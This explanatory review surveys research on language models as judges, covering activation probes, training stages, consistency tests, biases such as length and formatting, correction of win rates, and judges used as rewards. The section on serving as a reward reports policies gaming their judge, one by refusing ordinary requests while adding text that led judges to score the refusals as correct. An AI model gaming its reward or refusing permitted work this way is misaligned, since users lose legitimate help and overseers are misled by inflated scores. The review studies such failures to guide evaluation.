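Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained 20 points on RewardBench when researchers compared expected scores instead of reading a single-letter verdict, so a verdict can omit information the model has. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for more of this information in activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations of 50 open-weight judges from 21 model families on labelled pairs. Without changing the judges, they then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from the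 activations.

The table compares the probe with the judges' ordinary verdicts, averaged over both orders, so chance is 50%. The length score measures how well response length alone predicts the label.

| Benchmark | Length score | Verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 0.77 | 81.5% | 87.9% |
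| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 0.59 | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-Safe | 0.51 | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe's lead on LLMBar is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length, position, formatting and other surface features. The probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. On a subset with balanced lengths, the probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts scored 48.2%. This gap of about 20 points shows that the network held information about the better answer that the verdicts did not reflect. The RewardBench 2 result deserves less weight, since length alone apparently predicts those labels better than the probe does.

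On JudgeBench, where a judge more or less has to solve the problem, the probe did no better than the verdict. This is the expected result if the model lacks the knowledge, although a simple probe can also miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. The probe also gained only 1.5 points on Chatbot Arena votes, even though it had learned from human labels. That training makes it a small reward model. Its gains show that the information exists in the network, but a better prompt might not bring it out.

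### Format and error detection

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, tried to separate the form of a judgment from its accuracy. They trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B in two stages. In the SFT stage, it imitated step-by-step judgments by GPT-4o from cases where GPT-4o had picked the labelled answer in both orders of presentation. The DPO stage used questions that GPT-4o had failed. The model wrote several judgments for each question, and the researchers paired right ones with wrong ones. Each stage had about 20,000 examples.

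| Model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, prompted | 87.0% |
| Pretrained model, SFT on judgments | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, DPO on judgments | 91.8% |
| Pretrained model, SFT and DPO on judgments | 92.7% |

SFT on judgments raised the pretrained model to the level of the released model, which had already been through preference training. DPO added about 5 points to either model. In one maths example, both the SFT model and the final model analysed the answers step by step, but only the final model found the mistake. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a judgment from SFT and how to find errors from DPO.

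The scores are consistent with that account but don't prove it. The DPO stage used harder questions as well as a different training method, so either could explain the gain. About half of the final model's advantage over the released one comes from RewardBench's reasoning section, where the final model scored 98.8% and the released model 87.5%. Part of the training data came from PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's maths problems. The researchers checked for overlap with the test, but practice on solutions of the same kind would still help.

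### What SFT contributes

Ahrabian and colleagues measured the value of each training stage differently. They trained a reward model from every checkpoint on the same small human preference dataset, HelpSteer2, and tested the reward models on RewardBench.

| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
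| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 94.7% | 69.1% | 82.3% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 93.3% | 65.6% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3% | 68.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Hermes 3 8B (SFT and DPO) | 95.5% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 74.0% | 81.1% |

SFT added 11 points over the pretrained model, mostly on Chat Hard and Safety. The later Tülu 3 stages lowered the score by 4 points. A model evidently doesn't need preference training to be a good starting point for learning preferences, and a developer with labels could reasonably begin from the SFT checkpoint.

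Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that training for human preferences slightly damages other abilities. The drop in reasoning surprised them because the last stage of Tülu 3's training includes mathematics. They used one small training set and a few checkpoints, so the exact order of the checkpoints could change with more data. The 11-point gain from SFT is much less likely to be due to chance.

All of these reward models learned from human labels before the test, so the 84.2% doesn't measure how well Tülu 3 8B SFT would judge when prompted. It does suggest that after SFT a model has most of what it needs to recognise a better response, and that a few thousand labelled pairs are enough to elicit it.

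### Judges trained without human labels

If a judge mainly lacks practice at finding errors, training on unlabelled pairs should improve it, provided that one answer in each pair is worse by design. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) built such pairs from about 20,000 real user prompts that called for reasoning. A chat model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, answered each prompt, then wrote a similar prompt with a different meaning and answered that one well. If the original asked for a poem about a goldfish, the altered prompt might ask how to feed one. The second answer is well written but doesn't do what the user asked, so it counts as the worse one.

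The judge was Llama 3 70B Instruct, which had already been through preference training. For each pair, the researchers sampled 15 written judgments and kept one that picked the intended answer, or dropped the pair if none did. They fine-tuned the judge on these judgments, used the improved judge to write new ones, and repeated this for five rounds.

| Judge | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
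|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted | 75.4% | 97.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| After five rounds on constructed pairs | 88.3% | 96.6% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 81.0% |
| After four rounds on human-labelled pairs | 87.0% | 94.1% | 77.2% | 91.6% | 85.1% |

Constructed pairs worked about as well as human labels from HelpSteer2, but the gains were narrow. Chat Hard rose by 25 points, though most of that section comes from LLMBar, whose largest adversarial subset consists of pairs very similar to the constructed ones. Reasoning rose by only 2.5 points, even though every training prompt was a reasoning prompt. So the judge seems to have learned to check whether an answer fits the request rather than to solve harder problems.

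Agreement with people improved less, from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench and from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2, whose labels combine ratings of correctness, helpfulness and other qualities.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning instead. They trained two released instruct models, both of which had already had preference training, on 22,000 pairs of answers. Of these, 17,000 were made with altered prompts, and 5,000 contained a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. The judge wrote out its reasoning, gave a verdict and received a reward if it chose the intended answer. The researchers tested the trained judges on the two parts of PPE.

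| Judge | Correctness | Human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, prompted | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| J1 70B | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompted | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| J1 8B | 59.2% | 60.3% |

The 70B results show the difference between knowledge and taste more clearly than any others here. Accuracy on correctness rose by 7 points, and by 13 on the maths pairs, but accuracy on votes hardly changed, so practice at finding errors did not help the judge predict what voters like. The 8B judge improved on both correctness and votes, probably because it had been so close to chance that it was failing at something more basic than taste.

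There may also have been little taste left to learn. A 27B DeepSeek reward model trained on 237,000 preference pairs had the best result on the votes in this comparison, at 68.3%, only 2.4 points above the prompted Llama 70B. ArmoRM, an 8B reward model trained on about a million pairs, got 60.6%. An instruction-only 70B model might have more to learn, since it would not have picked up any taste from preference training, but neither study tested one.

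### Whether constructed pairs count as preference training

Constructed pairs are still preference data, because each comes with a label for the better response. A judge trained on them is therefore no longer instruction-only, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how well an instruction-only model judges. It is inaccurate to describe the extra training as "trained without preferences", even though it used no human preference labels.

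A label that records only whether an answer matches the answer key doesn't reflect anyone's preferences. If training on such labels closes the gap, the judge's weakness was in detecting errors rather than in knowing what people like.

Human preferences can still influence these judges. A chat model wrote the responses in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, and both studies started from judges that had been through preference training. Wang and colleagues list this starting point as a limitation, since their method needs a model whose judgments already match human preferences reasonably well. Whitehouse and colleagues also selected their final models by RewardBench accuracy, so that benchmark's labels affected model selection, though not training.

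### Inconsistent standards

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sage, a test of judges' consistency that needs no labels. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders and may call a tie. The first measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to fit a single ranking, so it also detects circular preferences.

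Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself between the two answer orders on 7.2% of pairs in the easier set, where six different models wrote the answers, and on 25.0% in the harder set, where one model wrote all six. People disagreed on 33.2% of the harder pairs, but different people judged each order, so that figure includes differences of opinion.

Feng and colleagues also compared released instruct models with judges that other developers trained from those models. The table shows the share of contradictory pairs on the harder set.

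| Released model | Prompted | Judge trained from it | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 68.7% | M-Prometheus 3B | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 68.7% | JudgeLRM 3B | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 81.5% | M-Prometheus 7B | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 81.5% | JudgeLRM 7B | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 76.5% | Prometheus 2 7B | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 57.3% | Skywork-Critic 8B | 44.0% |

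A judge that chose at random among A, B and a tie would contradict itself on 67% of pairs. Three of the four released models did so more often, probably because they strongly favored one position. Training helped in five of six cases, but the best judge still contradicted itself on 44% of pairs. JudgeLRM 3B got worse, and Feng and colleagues blame flawed patterns in its training data, which a small model may copy more readily. A judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone is not a good target.

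A judge can be inconsistent simply because it lacks knowledge. If it sees no difference between two answers, it has little to go on except their position. Across thirteen models, the share of contradictory pairs had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2. To isolate the effect of a shifting standard, Feng and colleagues had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. This gave the judge no new facts, yet contradictions fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that needed changing fell by 11.0%. Shifting standards therefore cause some of the inconsistency, but probably only a small part.

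*J1* shows that training can improve consistency without improving accuracy. In one version of the 8B judge, the researchers rewarded a verdict only if the judge was right in both orders. These are the results on PPE's correctness pairs:

| Judge | Average over both orders | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompted | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
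| J1 8B | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| J1 8B, rewarded for consistency | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

The consistency reward raised position-consistent accuracy by about 5 points and left average accuracy where it was.

Scoring each response separately has a similar effect. When the untrained Llama did this, it got 42.9% of pairs right and tied on 25.1%. With half a point for each tie, it scores 55.5%, about the same as the 54.4% it averaged over the two orders when it compared the responses. Without credit for ties, scoring separately looks 13 points better than comparing the responses in both orders, which got 30.2%.

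### Which tastes preference training teaches

Some preferences seem to appear only with preference training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked how strongly Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct favoured harmless options at each stage of training. The tendency stayed flat from the pretrained model through SFT and jumped at DPO. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, which also had a DPO stage, it stayed near its starting level throughout. The DPO pairs for the Instruct model rank chat responses, while those for the reasoning model rank the quality of reasoning. What a model learns from preference training depends on what the pairs compare, so knowing only that a judge has had DPO is a poor guide to its preferences.

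Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured biases that make a judge less accurate. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and had people and models compare each rewrite with a plainer version. Averaged over the features, the models' choices differed from the majority human choice about 40% of the time.

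The researchers traced some of this to the data behind the four reward models in the study. When only one of two answers in that data had a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time. People liked structure too, so the models disagreed with them fairly rarely. Annotators had a much weaker preference for jargon, choosing it 54.4% of the time, but the models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs rewritten to test it.

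Preference training can also weaken a bias that it created. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost, their average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench accuracy stayed about the same.

Length bias is harder to correct because people sometimes want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. It also cites work in which balancing lengths weakened the bias but lowered overall accuracy. In that work, balancing also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

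SFT can also teach unwelcome preferences. The same paper describes an experiment in which SFT on warm, friendly conversations made five models about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. The experiment measured what the models write, not how they judge, but it is a reason to check the tone of the answers an SFT checkpoint was trained on.

Judges' preference for their own text follows a different pattern. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a judge picked its own response with how often three stronger models picked that response. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B chose its own responses 25.6 percentage points more often than the stronger models chose them, and the Instruct version only 0.2 points more often. Post-training removed almost all of this excess, although the study doesn't separate SFT from preference training. Rewriting both models' answers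 in the same style also reduced the excess.

Part of that excess may come from an inability to judge. Suppose a weak model's answers deserve to win 10% of comparisons. If the model judges at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time and appear to have a 40-point bias. Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct had an excess of 41.7 points when paired with a 70B model, which this effect could easily explain.

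Judges also give higher scores to models that make the same mistakes as they do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine released instruct models mark answers to exam-style questions without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and tended to be lower for larger judges. Missing knowledge explains this better than taste does, because a judge that has the same gap in knowledge as the writer will accept the wrong answer. Nearly all of these judges had been through preference training, which evidently does not remove the bias.

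| Tendency | Effect of preference training |
|---|---|
| Favouring lists and structure | Teaches it, more strongly than the data warrants |
| Favouring length | Teaches it, and balancing the data has a cost |
| Favouring jargon | Teaches it, unless some pairs penalise it |
| Favouring harmless options | Teaches it if the pairs rank chat behaviour |
| Favouring the judge's own text | Unclear, but post-training as a whole reduced it in Llama 3.1 8B |
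| Accepting mistakes the judge would make | Does not remove it |

A judge trained on the wrong raters' preferences may therefore be worse than an instruction-only one for somebody who dislikes long, heavily formatted answers.

### Four tests for a particular judge

Four small experiments can show which explanation applies. Each should test both the instruction-only judge and the preference-trained model on the same labelled pairs. A change that helps both equally is worth keeping, but it doesn't explain the gap.

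| Test | What to change | A smaller gap points to |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Replace the letter with token probabilities, or score each response separately | Bad extraction |
| Reference | Add a verified correct answer to the prompt | Missing knowledge |
| Criteria | State what the raters value and which quality wins in a conflict | Unknown taste |
| Order | Show each pair in both orders and average the verdicts | An inconsistent standard |

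Suppose an SFT checkpoint scores 62% and the preference-trained version scores 72%. With reference answers, they score 80% and 82%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, so most of it came from not knowing the right answer. If stating the criteria instead raises the scores to 66% and 76%, the criteria help both models equally and don't explain the gap. Gaps also shrink near the top of the scale, so it is better to use pairs that are still hard after the answers or criteria are added.

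Starting with extraction makes sense because a method that hides the model's judgment can also hide the effect of the other changes. Ties should get half a point throughout.

If a reference doesn't help in the reference test, the judge may not be using it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a supplied answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training. One way to check is to have the judge answer the questions itself, then look separately at the pairs where its answer was wrong. Using the judge's own answers in place of verified references is risky. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges that did this performed better where their answers were right and worse where they were wrong.

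The instruction in the criteria test needs to rank qualities, not just list them. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges to rate answers on style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness before giving an overall verdict. Across four judges from 2023 and 2024, the overall scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with the style ratings and 0.11 with the conciseness ratings. Making a key fact wrong in each answer lowered a model's score by 13%, while making the answers sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because sarcasm affects a whole answer and the error only one fact, but the judges clearly applied their own weighting of the criteria. "Prefer the correct answer even if it is less polished" is therefore a better test instruction than "consider correctness and style".

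The order test needs two numbers: the accuracy averaged over both orders and the share of verdicts that change between them. If many verdicts change but the gap in average accuracy stays the same, inconsistency makes individual verdicts less reliable but does not explain the gap. Repeating the test with one written rubric per question then shows whether a shifting standard is the cause.

The sample size limits what these tests can detect. If a change switches a judge between right and wrong on 20% of 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points for the change in that judge's accuracy and about 7 for the change in the gap. With 1,000 pairs, the margins are about 3 and 4 points.

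### How far the two expectations hold

One expectation was that judging is just another instruction to follow, so a capable model should do it well and preference training should add fairly little. This holds best when the prompt settles which response is better and the model can check it. The small effect of DPO on Tülu 2 and the strong performance of reward models built from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint fit this expectation. But following the instruction is not enough on JudgeBench, where neither the verdicts nor the activations of 50 judges revealed much about which answer was right. To judge those answers, a model needs more ability at the task itself. The expectation is also weaker for preferences that the prompt doesn't mention. Olmo's preference for harmless options jumped at DPO, which shows that SFT does not supply all of these preferences.

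The other expectation, that a model trained only to imitate good answers would rank answers badly, is right about response likelihood, which SFT trains directly and which ranks responses at close to chance. It is too strong for prompted verdicts. Imitation can also teach more than this expectation implies. *Self-Taught Evaluators* trained its judge using only SFT on correct judgments, and the judge gained 13 points on RewardBench and 5.5 on HelpSteer2's human labels. Ye and colleagues had warned that a model could copy the wording of correct judgments without learning to tell good answers from bad, and Yu and colleagues' SFT stage, which imitated GPT-4o, did little better than a released model. After the first round, *Self-Taught Evaluators* instead trained the judge on its own correct judgments. A model may learn more from its own filtered attempts than from copying another model's, but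 the two studies also differ in their data and starting models, and neither tested this directly.

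## Deciding whether the judge is accurate enough for its use

How accurate a judge needs to be depends on how its verdicts are used. Comparing two systems over many prompts requires the least accuracy, because errors that favour neither system average out. Labelling pairs to train another model requires more, because that model can learn the judge's mistakes. Providing the reward in reinforcement learning requires the most, because training pushes the model towards responses that the judge scores too highly.

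### Comparing two systems

Suppose people prefer system A's response to system B's on a share w of prompts, and the judge agrees with them on a share a of pairs, whichever system wrote the better response. The judge picks A either because A is better and the judge is right, or because B is better and the judge is wrong:

observed win rate = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

With a judge accuracy of 0.65 and a true win rate of 0.60, A's measured win rate is 0.39 + 0.14 = 0.53, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 3. In general, a judge with accuracy a multiplies the lead by 2a − 1, which is 0.3 here. The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead grows as the inverse square of the measured lead, so this judge needs 1 / 0.3², or about eleven, times as many comparisons as a perfect one. An 80% chance of detecting A's lead requires about 2,200 comparisons instead of 190.

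| Judge accuracy | Observed win rate when the true rate is 60% | Comparisons needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51% | 100 times |
| 60% | 52% | 25 times |
| 65% | 53% | 11 times |
| 70% | 54% | 6 times |
| 80% | 56% | 3 times |
| 90% | 58% | 1.6 times |

A language model judge can cost less than human labelers even when it needs eleven times as many comparisons. At the prices Lambert gives, 2,200 verdicts from a strong language model cost less than $22, and 190 human labels cost $190 or more.

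The table also shows how accuracy affects the number of comparisons needed. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, evaluation examples raised the judge's accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, which would cut the number of comparisons from eleven times the minimum to three times. DPO raised Tülu 2 70B's accuracy by 0.9 points, which would cut the number only from 6.8 times the minimum to 6.2 times.

### When the errors favour one system

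The calculation assumes that the judge's errors have nothing to do with which system wrote the response. If they do, the judge has two accuracies: q_A on pairs where A's response is better, and q_B on pairs where B's is better. The formula becomes

observed win rate = q_A × w + (1 − q_B) × (1 − w)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both start from this relation, which goes back to work on medical screening tests. Suppose the judge favors B's longer answers, so that q_A is 0.55 and q_B is 0.75. Its average accuracy is still 65%, but when A truly wins 60% of the time, A's observed win rate is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The judge therefore puts B ahead, and adding prompts only makes this wrong result look more certain.

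Real judges can rank two models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B mark two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Both judges are released chat models and probably had preference training. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero, because they were much worse at marking Gemma 3 12B's answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

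If q_A and q_B are known, the true win rate follows:

w = (observed win rate + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

In the example, (0.43 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.30 recovers 0.60. In practice, both accuracies are estimates from human labels, and when the judge is weak, the small denominator magnifies their errors. Lee and colleagues show that about 200 labels can narrow the estimate to a range of 10 points when the two accuracies are 90% and 70%. If the judge is 65% accurate on both kinds of pair, using the formula with 200 labels leaves a margin of about 22 points either way, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Counting the 200 human preferences directly, without the judge, would give a margin of 7 points.

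By this comparison, a corrected judge beats using the same labels directly only if its accuracy is above about 85%, assuming it is equally accurate on both kinds of pair. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Reusing one set of error rates for several systems saves labels but is risky. In Fiedler's biology test, correcting both models with shared error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. The most reliable method in his tests, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

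estimate = human win rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on all pairs − judge's win rate on labelled pairs)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge does little harm or good. With a judge at 65% accuracy, 200 labels are worth about 220 without the judge, and at 85% they are worth about 380. On the biology questions, this method put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

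### Labelling pairs to train another model

The win-rate formula applies to training labels too. If 80% of people prefer one kind of response to another, a judge with 65% accuracy will label that kind as better about 59% of the time. A model trained on those labels still learns the preference, but more weakly. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the model learns the pattern. Choosing the best and worst of several responses helps, since the judge then only needs to recognise large differences.

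Garg and colleagues tested this in 2025 with two small models that labelled their own responses. The first, one of the few clearly instruction-only judges in the literature, was a pretrained Llama 3.2 1B that they had fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 example answers written by people. The second, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, is probably instruction-only too. Each model wrote four responses to each of 4,000 prompts and was then trained with DPO on pairs of the responses with the highest and lowest Yes-probability scores. For comparison, the researchers also trained the models on pairs chosen by scores out of five and on pairs chosen by an 8B Skywork reward model.

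| Model | Source of the labels | Average of five tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | No DPO | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | Own scores out of five | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | Own Yes-probabilities | 13.2% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | Reward model | 14.9% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | No DPO | 50.8% | 68.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Own scores out of five | 48.0% | 69.6% |
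| Mistral 7B Instruct | Own Yes-probabilities | 54.4% | 78.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Reward model | 53.1% | 77.4% |

The paper lists Mistral's average without DPO as 53.5%, but the model's five scores average 50.8%. The AlpacaEval score is the share of 500 answers that GPT-4o mini preferred to an older OpenAI model's answers, so AlpacaEval is the closest of the five tests to a preference judgment.

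Mistral did about as well when trained on its own labels as on the reward model's. The Llama result is weaker than its average suggests, because nearly all of the gain came from one set of school science questions, where the score rose from 22% to 46%. Llama had scored 33% on those questions before SFT, which left it repeating itself, so DPO may mostly have repaired that damage. On AlpacaEval, the reward model's labels were clearly better. Each figure comes from a single training run, and no run used random labels, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed.

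In a larger study, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave judges a reference answer to each prompt and instructions on how to use it. Across eleven released chat models and five datasets with human labels, this raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%, where chance is 50%. Weak judges gained most. Mistral 7B v0.3 rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Qwen2.5 72B rose only from 83.4% to 84.6%.

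They then used the method to train two models. Llama 3 8B Instruct already had preference training, while Qwen2.5-7B-SFT had only instruction tuning, from fine-tuning the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B on the Tülu 3 SFT mixture. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with preference training, wrote references for 60,000 prompts for about $40, and both models were first fine-tuned on these with SFT. Each model then wrote five responses to every prompt, compared them in all ten pairings, and was trained with DPO on the best and worst. The alternative was to have the 8B reward model ArmoRM choose the pairs.

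| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen SFT, AlpacaEval | Qwen SFT, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, own verdicts without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, own verdicts with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

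With references, the models' own verdicts worked about as well as the reward model, and slightly better for Qwen. More strikingly for an instruction-only judge, Qwen's verdicts without references came within 2 points of the reward model on both tests. By then Qwen had been trained to imitate 60,000 answers from a preference-trained model, which will have taught it something about preferences, but it had not been trained on any labelled preference pairs.

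Two things make this less impressive. On Arena-Hard, choosing pairs by how many words a response shared with the reference raised Qwen's score from 56.5 to 67.4, so much of the gain there required no judgment. The same method added only 2 points on AlpacaEval. Both tests also use OpenAI models as judges, so the scores measure those models' preferences, which might differ from people's. Shi and colleagues found that references helped Qwen least on creative tasks, and they suspect that using references well on open-ended prompts requires post-training beyond SFT.

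### Serving as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) keeps changing its responses to get higher scores from the judge. It can therefore learn to produce responses that the judge overrates, even if no such responses appeared in the data used to measure the judge's accuracy.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge, in place of true preferences. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges on about 164,000 of its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these judges gave only a score. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the reference judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained three released instruct models against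 the judges for up to 1,200 steps, while the reference judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained against a judge that did not reason learned to exploit it. The training judge's scores climbed to nearly 9, while the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the exploitation, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

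The judges' agreement with the reference judge gave little warning. In the table, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
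| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The same thing happened with judges that compared two responses. The policy exploited one that did not reason, even though that judge agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs. This is far higher than any instruction-only judge's rate of agreement with people.

The rising scores in the last two rows are also a bad sign. The researchers read the outputs of a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it declined ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to score the refusals as correct. The reference judge accepted these outputs even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against them. GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard, accepted them too, and the policy scored 89.6% on that benchmark's creative writing prompts, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3. Reasoning had made the training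 judge hard to exploit in ways the reference judge would detect, but the policy found a weakness that both judges shared.

All of these judges were released models fine-tuned on the reference judge's scores, so the study is only indirect evidence about instruction-only judges. The closest case is a baseline in which Qwen3 4B, a released model without judge training, reasoned and scored the policies. Its scores rose quickly, but the reference judge's scores showed only limited improvement. An instruction-only judge that answers with one word has neither the fine-tuning nor the reasoning, so it would probably be even easier to exploit. Short training runs may be safer, since training a pretrained maths model on its own endogenous reward helped in Li and colleagues' experiment.

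Training a judge on human preference data does not remove the problem. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on people's choices between websites. One took only the site's code as input, and the other took only a recording of a program using the site. Using the code-only model as the reward for a 9B model led to longer code and more sites that failed to build than using the recording-only model did (18.7% against 11.5%).

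### A procedure for choosing

1. **Label 300 to 500 pairs.** Take them from the prompts and systems that matter, and hide which system wrote which response. Have a second person label about 100 of them, to see how often people disagree.
2. **Measure accuracy in both orders.** Average over the two orders and give half a point for ties, so that chance is 50%. The judge should also beat always picking the longer response. With 300 pairs, the margin is about 5 points.
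3. **Count the verdicts that change with the order.** If many do, try expected scores or Yes-probabilities before changing the model. Choose the prompt on one half of the pairs and report accuracy on the other.
4. **For a comparison of systems, measure accuracy separately for each.** With 150 pairs won by each system, the difference between q_A and q_B has a margin of about 11 points. A true difference of 11 points would make two equal systems look like 55.5% and 44.5%, which is more than the 3-point lead that a 65% judge shows for a true win rate of 60%.
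5. **Test the alternatives on the same pairs.** Public reward models and stronger chat models cost little to try.

| Use | An instruction-only judge is enough if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems | The observed lead is larger than its possible bias could produce | Use a more accurate judge, or count people's preferences directly |
| Labelling pairs | It clearly beats chance and the length rule, and people prefer the trained model to the old one | Add reference answers, or use a reward model |
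| Reward | No evidence supports this beyond short runs | Use a program that checks answers where possible, or a trained judge with regular human checks |

Training a new judge is the last option to consider. Chi and colleagues trained a 9B reward model on 20,160 human choices between websites, and it agreed with people on 70.8% of new pairs. The best prompted judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 69.1% without that training. At $1 a label, the training data for a 1.7-point gain would cost about $20,000, though a small reward model is cheaper to run. A few hundred labels are enough to choose between existing judges but probably too few to train a good one.

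Whichever judge supplies the reward, people should compare samples of the policy's current responses with earlier ones throughout training. If the judge's score keeps rising after people stop preferring the newer responses, training should stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint.
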